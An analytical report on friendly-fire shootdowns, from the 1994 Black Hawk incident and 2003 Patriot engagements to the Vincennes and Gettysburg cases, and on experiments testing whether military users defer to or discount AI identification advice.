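The board's president blamed the wrong Mode I code for the lack of a Mode I reply. GAO rejected this, citing an Air Force analysis of the settings the lead pilot said he had used. On two of his attempts, the F-15 should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, whatever its code. No one has explained why it didn't. The AWACS did receive friendly replies from the helicopters in both modes, intermittently at first, about seven minutes before the shootdown, and later continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes the helicopters and fighters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. The board's president found no evidence that the controllers ever noticed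 the replies.

The brief Mode IV reply was the best evidence the pilots had, because an enemy has almost no way to send a valid encrypted reply. It should have counted for more than the silence that followed. The investigation board president's opinion, reprinted in GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, lists several possible reasons for that silence, including mountains in the way and two helicopters' replies garbling each other. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a positive Mode IV reply, but nine days later he testified that it had lasted only a second and called it an "anomaly". His two later attempts got no answer. The wingman's single attempt also got none, but in tests after the shootdown his equipment could not display Mode IV replies, so his result may have meant nothing.

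The lead pilot reported the contact again. This time an AWACS controller said he had radar returns at that position but did not say they might be friendly. The pilots now knew something was there, and the people who should have known about any friendly aircraft had mentioned none.

The rules required a visual identification. The lead pilot looked for three to four seconds, and the wingman looked for two to three seconds from farther away. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on their sides, where a Hind, the Russian-built helicopter that Iraq flew, carries weapons. None of the Black Hawk pictures used in the pilots' training showed these tanks, and the Army had taken its helicopter photographs from the ground. The board concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings at that speed, height and distance. The lead pilot told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and no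 hostile behavior. He assumed that the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He checked a booklet of silhouettes and then called them Hinds.

The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he saw two helicopters. The accident board thought that the lead pilot had reasonably taken this as confirmation. A military judge who examined the charges against the wingman thought it more likely that the lead pilot had announced the attack before the answer came. If so, the lead pilot had decided to attack without the wingman's confirmation. He made one last Mode I check, got no reply and fired. The wingman then shot down the other helicopter at his direction.

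### How this differs from automation bias

The pilots acted on the absence of replies to their IFF interrogations, but the lead pilot also dismissed a friendly reply from the same equipment. Automation bias would have led him to give that reply too much weight. Instead, he kept the readings that fitted his expectation and explained away the one that didn't. Training him to distrust the equipment might have made him dismiss the friendly reply even faster.

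A calculation with invented numbers shows how an expectation can be counted twice. Suppose the pilot starts 99% sure the helicopters are hostile, and an encrypted friendly reply is 20 times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. Leaving the silences aside, the reply lowers the probability of "hostile" to about 83%. That is below the 90% firing threshold from the earlier example, so the pilot should hold fire.

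If the pilot is three times as likely to see a "Hind" on the visual pass when the helicopter is a real Hind as when it is a Black Hawk carrying fuel tanks, the glimpse raises the probability to about 94%, enough to fire. But if he would have seen a Hind in either case because he expected one, the glimpse adds no evidence and the probability stays at 83%. The original 99% already includes his expectation, so treating the glimpse as new evidence counts that expectation twice.

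Several of the changes made after the shootdown fit this diagnosis. Commanders put Black Hawk flight times on the daily tasking order, which corrected pilots' expectations before takeoff. They also gave pilots stronger evidence against a false expectation by equipping the helicopters with radios that could reach the fighters, painting white stripes on the rotor blades and requiring a successful Mode IV check before any aircraft entered the zone.

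### Practical drift or individual error

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook finds no single culprit for the shootdown and explains it through "practical drift", in which everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. People adapt rules to make their work easier, and each change looks safe because nothing goes wrong. The written procedure called for one AWACS controller to hand over each aircraft to another when it entered the zone. In practice the crews didn't do this for helicopters, which normally stayed near the border for a short time. On April 14 the helicopters flew much deeper, and the controller responsible for the zone didn't know they were there. The AWACS senior director answered "No one is responsible" when asked who was responsible for tracking them, according to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

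The best argument for practical drift is that so many safeguards failed on the same morning. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 separate mistakes, which are very unlikely to have all been unrelated. Different F-15 pilots would also have taken off with the same incomplete schedule and received the same replies from the AWACS.

Those who emphasize individual error can point out that the pilots had plenty of time. The mission director on the ground told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refueled and come back before the helicopters could leave the zone to the south. The Air Force had judged this officer blameless, so he had less reason than others to shift blame. The wingman said they should have made another pass.

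The pilots were also supposed to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to a command officer aboard the AWACS, who could stop it. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had ignored several orders from such an officer to break off an intercept, and the director of operations had then met with the F-15 detachment and told them the officer's word was final. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at that meeting, though officials said the fighter pilots all knew about the incident.

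The task force commander thought the pilots had hurried because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes behind them and might have taken credit for a shootdown. This is weaker evidence because the commander later received a letter of admonition and lost his command, so he had an interest in emphasizing the pilots' role.

GAO found it hard to say whether the helicopters would have been saved if the pilots had called the command officer. He heard the intercept on the radio and did not intervene. He testified that he had not expected the pilots to act so quickly.

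Practical drift is the better explanation for why the F-15 pilots did not know about the helicopters, but their attack on an unknown aircraft within minutes had more to do with their own choices. Sharing information more reliably would address the drift, but it would not make a pilot take a second look. The courts and the Air Force never settled the matter. The only court-martial, of the AWACS senior director for dereliction of duty, ended in acquittal, and the Air Force barred both F-15 pilots from flying duty for three years.

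### What an AI identification would have changed

Even if the F-15s had carried an AI identification aid that correctly labeled the contacts as friendly Black Hawks, the lead pilot might still have fired. A machine had already indicated "friend" for one second, and he had dismissed it. A label that stayed on the display would have been harder to ignore, especially if it had appeared before he called the helicopters Hinds and had come with a reason he could check. The most useful message would have been that two Black Hawks had left Zakhu about half an hour earlier and that the AWACS was receiving their IFF replies. The aid would have needed only access to information the AWACS crew already had to produce that message, without having to recognize a helicopter.

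If the aid had wrongly labeled the contacts as Hinds, the outcome would probably have been the same, since the pilots fired without any such label. Like the pilots, an image model trained only on pictures of Black Hawks without external tanks might have mistaken the tanks for weapons. A wrong label could also have removed the remaining chances to stop the attack, because the lead pilot might not have asked his wingman to confirm and the command officer might have been even less likely to step in. If commanders had trusted the aid enough to drop the visual pass, the pilots could have fired from much farther away.

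An aid that relied on the same faulty codes could have been the most misleading. It would have found no correct Mode I code, almost no Mode IV reply and no friendly flight scheduled at that time, and could have reported "hostile" with high confidence. This would have looked to the pilots like independent confirmation. A better design would report "unknown" when its only evidence is a missing reply, and would check every mode. The helicopters' Mode II codes matched the day's tasking order, so an aid connected to the AWACS could have identified them even with the wrong Mode I code. An aid that used only the F-15's own equipment might not have received those replies.

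The Black Hawk case involved fighter pilots, so it applies more directly to air combat than the airline evidence does. In combat beyond visual range, however, the pilot has no visual pass and often has less time. Both differences probably make a false expectation harder to correct.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

US forces lost three more aircraft to friendly fire in the first days of the war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the main official account from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, confirms that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on March 1 (the morning of March 2 in Kuwait). Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly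 fire', crews eject* (Jennings, 2026) reports that neither government said which Kuwaiti unit had fired.

The *Wall Street Journal* gave the more detailed account, citing three people familiar with the initial reports. According to Rogoway's (2026) summary of that account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Rogoway could not confirm this but found it plausible, partly because the damage to one F-15E looked more like damage from a small air-to-air missile than from a large ground-launched one.

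*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes a June broadcast on Iranian state television in which three men with hidden faces said they were Iranian pilots. They said they had bombed a US Army camp in Kuwait from two F-5 fighters flying below 50 feet, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. CENTCOM mentioned Iranian aircraft, but not this raid or any effect it had on the Kuwaitis. Binnie also described the F/A-18 account as uncorroborated.

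Neither government appears to have published the investigation's findings by early December 2026. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service had listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. The listing supports that classification but does not explain the cause.

If the F/A-18 account is right, expectation may have played a part, because a pilot defending Kuwait from a real attack had good reason to expect hostile aircraft. The 1994 pilots faced no attack and had time to wait. Three shootdowns by one pilot would suggest that the first misidentification carried over to the other aircraft, although no public evidence establishes this. If a ground battery fired instead, the US Navy's downing of its own F/A-18 in December 2024 would be a closer comparison. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports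 that rushed training and failed equipment contributed to that incident. No public account of the Kuwait incident mentions an AI identification aid.

On December 4, 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted the F-16 by mistake, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and the full investigation is continuing. Iran first claimed responsibility and later blamed US friendly fire, according to *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz* (Cunningham, 2026). That reversal is another reason to be cautious about the F-5 pilots' story.

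## Human approval without independent judgment in air defense crews

Air defense crews on land and at sea have worked with automated identification since the 1980s, much longer than fighter pilots have. A person usually has to approve each shot, but that approval is only nominal control if the person lacks the information, skill or time to question the machine's output.

Nominal control differs from automation bias because the crew may have no other information to check the machine against. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine could have looked at their other instruments. Without such a source, even a careful and skeptical operator will approve the machine's mistakes. In the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, d, the chance that a check reveals the error, is then close to zero.

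### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system. Its computers classify whatever the radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, display the classifications to operators as icons on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

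John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception.

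At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them as it began its descent. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen then showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

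The crew sent an IFF interrogation and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was classified, which is consistent with the one-minute figure if the three minutes include the missile's flight.

The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted mode, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although a complete power failure aboard the Tornado would have disabled Mode 1 too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their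 headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

The crew's IFF check was also less independent than it seemed, because the computer had already used the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Waiting would have been a better check, although it could have killed the crew if the missile had been real. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

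After this shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire. On April 2, according to Hawley, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. He attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker was searching for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

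If Hawley's account is right, nobody knowingly approved this shot. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode. This mode confusion was possible because the standby procedure gave one switch two different effects. Hawley gives no decision time for this case, but he notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time even to ask a higher authority for permission to fire.

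The official public summary gave much less detail. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries mistook the jet for a missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but the summary gave no reason for the mistake. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight.

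### What the 18% figure measures

US Patriot units had 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two brought down friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports this as a fratricide rate of 18%.

Eleven engagements are too few to establish a rate. If each one had the same independent chance of ending in fratricide, two cases in 11 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%, using a 95% confidence interval. Even that range is unreliable, because commanders changed the procedures between the two shootdowns and the risk may not have stayed the same. The count is also disputable. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, because he includes a US F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar had locked on to the jet.

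The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy launches. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine, the same two shootdowns of friendly aircraft would have been about 2% of its engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, instead compared the shootdowns with the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 batteries, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very rare error can make up a large share of the shots.

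Neither figure measures how much control the crews had. Measuring that would require knowing how many times the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft and how many of those errors the operators caught. The 18% includes only errors that ended in a launch.

### Undertrained crews or badly developed software

Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. The operators may press the button, but they have no basis for refusing to.

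He led the Army's study of how the shootdowns became possible and found causes going back more than a decade. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught crews about it. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army put less experienced people in its crews and trained them less. It encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system without question. An Army board criticized the training as "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

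The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", which is consistent with Hawley. The crew had met the Army's training standard, but that standard included little practice in recognizing false alarms.

Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had warned the Army about these problems in 1992 and the shootdowns proved him right. By 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, because people are so poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then stepping in at once. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army changed its training after 2003, but Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

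In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials first settle the requirements, and a contractor then designs and builds the system. Its operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Confusing displays therefore reach the field, along with hazards that an experienced user would have noticed early.

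Ding's best evidence is that the military already knew about some of Patriot's faults. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it properly. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have prevented many errors, since they would have had just as little time and information to override the computer.

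The Tornado case mostly supports Ding on that point. Training would not have repaired the Tornado's IFF, connected the battery to headquarters or narrowed the computer's criteria. But the Army could have told the crew that Patriot sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that would have required no new software. In the F/A-18 case, either training or a design change might have been enough. A director who fully understood the automatic mode would not have given the order, and a warning on the display that "ready" meant "fire" might have stopped a director who had forgotten.

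Ding's broader theory is harder to test because the waterfall process was standard for US military software, so it also produced many systems that had no such accidents. His contrasting case is the scheduling software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with its users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. This is a good example of fast repair, but scheduling flights is very different from identifying targets. Hawley also criticizes the waterfall process, so he and Ding disagree mainly about how much a better crew could have achieved with the same system.

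### What the *Vincennes* crew saw

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's automated air defense system. People often describe the shootdown as the reverse of Patriot, with a crew rejecting a computer that was right. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported it as military and descending.

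The Navy's investigation, the Fogarty report, supports only part of that version. According to Ding, the investigators found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including the aircraft's increasing altitude, but the operators reported that it was descending as it approached. Even the correct altitude did not identify the aircraft, however. Kahn and colleagues give "friend", "unknown" and "hostile" as examples of the identities Aegis can assign. The crew would have had to work out for themselves that a climbing aircraft was more likely to be an airliner than an attacker.

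The displays also had no indicator for the rate of change in altitude. To see that the aircraft was climbing, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it.

A mix-up of track numbers may explain why several people reported a descent. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, the number another ship had assigned to it. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Alternatively, operators may have mistaken the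 decreasing distance to the airliner for a decreasing altitude.

The Navy and Congress put more weight on "scenario fulfillment", another name for the expectation-driven perception that affected the F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994. Later analysts thought information overload and awkward displays were better explanations. These explanations can all be partly true, since a crew that expected an attack would have been less likely to question a report of a descending aircraft.

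Only some of the explanations for the USS Vincennes shootdown involve anyone rejecting correct data. If the track numbers were mixed up, the crew believed the computer's answer but had unknowingly asked about another aircraft. They had four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, longer than the Patriot crew had, but they were also fighting Iranian boats. The system contained the correct information, but not in a form the crew could easily use.

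### How the Army and Navy used similar systems

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis because the two systems offer similar levels of automation but the Army and Navy used them differently.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Range of modes | From manual identification to automatic firing | Much the same |
| Usual practice | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
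| Attitude taught to crews | React quickly and trust the system | The equipment can fail, and the crew is responsible |

Kahn and colleagues report that in at least one of the 2003 Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. Requiring human approval therefore did not by itself make the operators check the identification.

The comparison shows how procedures can influence reliance on similar machines, but it does not establish that the Navy's approach was safer, because the two services face different threats and there were very few accidents to compare. Kahn and colleagues also base their description of the Navy's skeptical attitude partly on a 1991 training manual. The manual cannot show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier, and the Navy may have written it with that accident in mind.

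The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short, it tells the crew to assume that the contact is an enemy, which is essentially what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. A rule like this can make sailors' training to doubt their equipment irrelevant when they have to hurry.

### The USS *Gettysburg*

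Another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024. The jets were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* after the strike group's first attack on the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. One crew ejected before the first missile hit their jet, and they survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

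The ship had misidentified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF system had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working that night. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Seck adds that Link 16, the datalink between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and had labeled the two jets "unknown".

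Like the Patriot crew, these sailors took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy. The Patriot crew could not have known that the Tornado's IFF had failed, but somebody could have told the *Gettysburg* sailors about the fault, which was on their own ship.

Navy investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they considered wrong given all the information available. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and trusting the accuracy of the ship's technology too much, according to *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the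 decision strongly enough. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

Software also contributed to the incident. A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. As with Patriot, the crew was poorly prepared for a fault the developers should have removed.

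The captain had more than nominal control if the investigators are right that he had enough information to hold fire. Outsiders cannot judge how clear that information was, because the Navy redacted much of the report. After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but Seck reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

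### Which of these conditions a fighter pilot shares

A fighter pilot who commits late has about as little time to decide as the Patriot crew did. The pilot may also be under attack, which would make waiting for better evidence dangerous.

Pilots usually have more information than the Patriot crew, who had only a symbol, no IFF response and a poor radio connection. Pilots can also change course to see a contact from another angle, or turn away, whereas the battery could not move. But pilots lose much of this advantage if the AI has already used the same evidence or the enemy is jamming the sensors that provide it.

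Fighter pilots also tend to be more skilled at their job than Patriot operators. Hawley found that the Army moved Patriot operators out of hands-on roles before they became truly proficient, while fighter pilots spend years learning air combat. That experience does not make pilots good at recognizing an aid's mistakes. Patriot crews were good at their drills too, but nobody had taught them when the computer was likely to be wrong.

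A pilot who flies the aircraft and fires the weapon is less exposed to the boredom Vane described, and to an order like the one that launched the missile at the F/A-18. Directing uncrewed wingmen would remove part of that protection. A pilot who has to approve a shot by a drone many miles away may see only a symbol and a recommendation, both based on the drone's sensors, and have a few seconds to answer. This pilot's position is much closer to the Patriot crew's than to that of a pilot firing at a target on their own radar.

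## Whether military users defer to AI advice or discount it

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and almost nothing to check the computer against. Many writers on military AI expect much the same from anyone who must approve a machine's recommendation quickly. Their argument has four steps:

1. The aid is usually right.
2. The user cannot check its advice in the time available.
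3. Users who cannot check the advice defer to it.
4. Human approval therefore adds no safeguard.

Small Wars Journal (2026) illustrates the second step with an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to respond to a target the system has already classified. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* adds that operators have the same information gaps as the system but can process far less information. On the fourth step, Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues that authorizing an attack does not by itself make a person able to judge whether it is lawful.

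*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) calls on Congress to require human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. That requirement would achieve little if the fourth step of the argument is right.

The third step is a claim about behavior, which experiments can test. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar at the University of Haifa, objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume it without evidence. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) points to the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is the better source.

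But skepticism among users would not be enough to refute the conclusion. Suppose an aid recommends 100 shots, of which 10 are wrong. A pilot who approves everything fires all 10 wrong shots. A suspicious pilot who has no way to check the recommendations, and refuses 30 of them more or less at random, fires 70 shots, of which about 7 are wrong. The share of wrong shots is still about 10%, and the pilot has given up about 27 good ones. A pilot with useful evidence might refuse 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 9 of the 90 right ones, and so fire 83 shots, of which 2 are wrong. Requiring a pilot's approval lowers the share of wrong shots only if pilots refuse wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice, so an experiment has to measure the two refusal rates separately.

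### How often cadets followed wrong advice

The largest experiment on this subject used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most of these rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and the participant could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time.

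Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. A change could be a correction or a mistake, so these figures measure how much the AI influenced people but not how often it misled them.

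*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time the researchers separated correct advice from incorrect advice, and they counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer by looking. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice, which the paper calls "algorithm aversion", at almost the same rate (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the comparison group).

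The paper describes these percentages as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its trial counts are too high for that. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier trials should have included AI advice, close to the 516 the paper reports. Advice that is right at random contradicts about half of all first answers, so contradictions alone would have come to only about 260.

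The 3.9% is therefore a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The rate was about twice as high on the trials with wrong advice. A separate regression in the paper, limited to those trials, gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
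| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change the answer after right advice ("aversion") | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of right-advice trials (if half the advice was right) | about 89% | about 90% |

The "aversion" figure has a more serious problem. Only switching to the AI's answer counted as following its advice, so participants who already had the right answer when the AI agreed with them seem to have been counted as averse. That would explain the implausible 89% in the last row.

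A rough estimate shows how much this matters. Cadets were right 77% of the time in the untimed practice rounds. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start in about 199 of the 229 "aversion" cases. The cadet was wrong and rejected the correction in only about 30. Cadets would have had about 59 chances to accept a correction, so their rejection rate would be about 50%. The same calculation gives about 80% for the public, who were right 52% of the time in practice. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed accuracy. If time pressure had cut the cadets' accuracy to 67%, their rejection rate would be about 66%.

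The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public still holds after the correction, but the finding that the two groups were equally averse does not. Cadets may have accepted the AI's corrections more readily than the public did. The paper's claim that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups is based on the same faulty count.

Aversion is also a doubtful name for this behavior. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from the AI as after advice from the human analyst, so there was no sign that they discounted advice because it came from an algorithm. The AI was right only half the time, so a cadet who was right 77% of the time would have done best to ignore it.

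It is not clear why the cadets did better. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin suggest that West Point's military and AI education may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) went further in its headline, although the experiment did not train anyone. The paper's regression offers little evidence that AI knowledge was the reason, since participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

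The cadets were much better at the task than the public, who scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a short practice session is a crude measure of skill. The cadets had also volunteered, and they answered three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

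### Whether it matters that the adviser is an AI

Two other experiments found that military personnel preferred a human source to an AI.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants used a replica of a real AI targeting tool and decided whether to approve strikes. According to Shereshevsky, they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

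More detailed information narrowed the difference. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) says the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario. According to the abstract, the added detail reduced the aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that it eliminated the gap between the AI and human sources. Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias.

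That last finding should be read narrowly because the experiments compared approval of AI recommendations with approval of human ones. Participants could have preferred the human source and still approved too many strikes from both. Participants who became more willing to approve the AI's strikes after seeing source data made better decisions only if those strikes were justified.

Operators in a real targeting cell may also defer to AI more than participants in an experiment do. Another reader on Schneier on Security quotes the paper's reference to reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected combatants in Gaza, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen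 to accept. Even so, an operator with a long list of targets faces pressure that participants judging a few scenarios do not. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI that finds 50 in a day.

The French experiment is especially relevant to air combat because half of its participants flew in fighter squadrons. In *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) tested 37 student military pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators with real experience of close air support (attacking enemies on the ground near friendly troops). In each of 64 trials, a human controller on the ground and an AI drone sent different pictures of the supposed target, and the participant had five seconds to pick one.

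Both pictures matched the description of the target, and the researchers had chosen pairs in which neither picture looked more likely to be correct. Participants therefore had to rely mainly on each picture's source and that source's displayed reliability, which was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

| Stated reliability | Students chose the human | Operational crew chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
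| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually chose the more reliable source, even when it was the AI. When the human and the AI were equally reliable, the operational crew clearly favored the human. The students' 60% preference for the human could have been due to chance, as could the difference between the two groups. Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, more experienced group to favor the AI.

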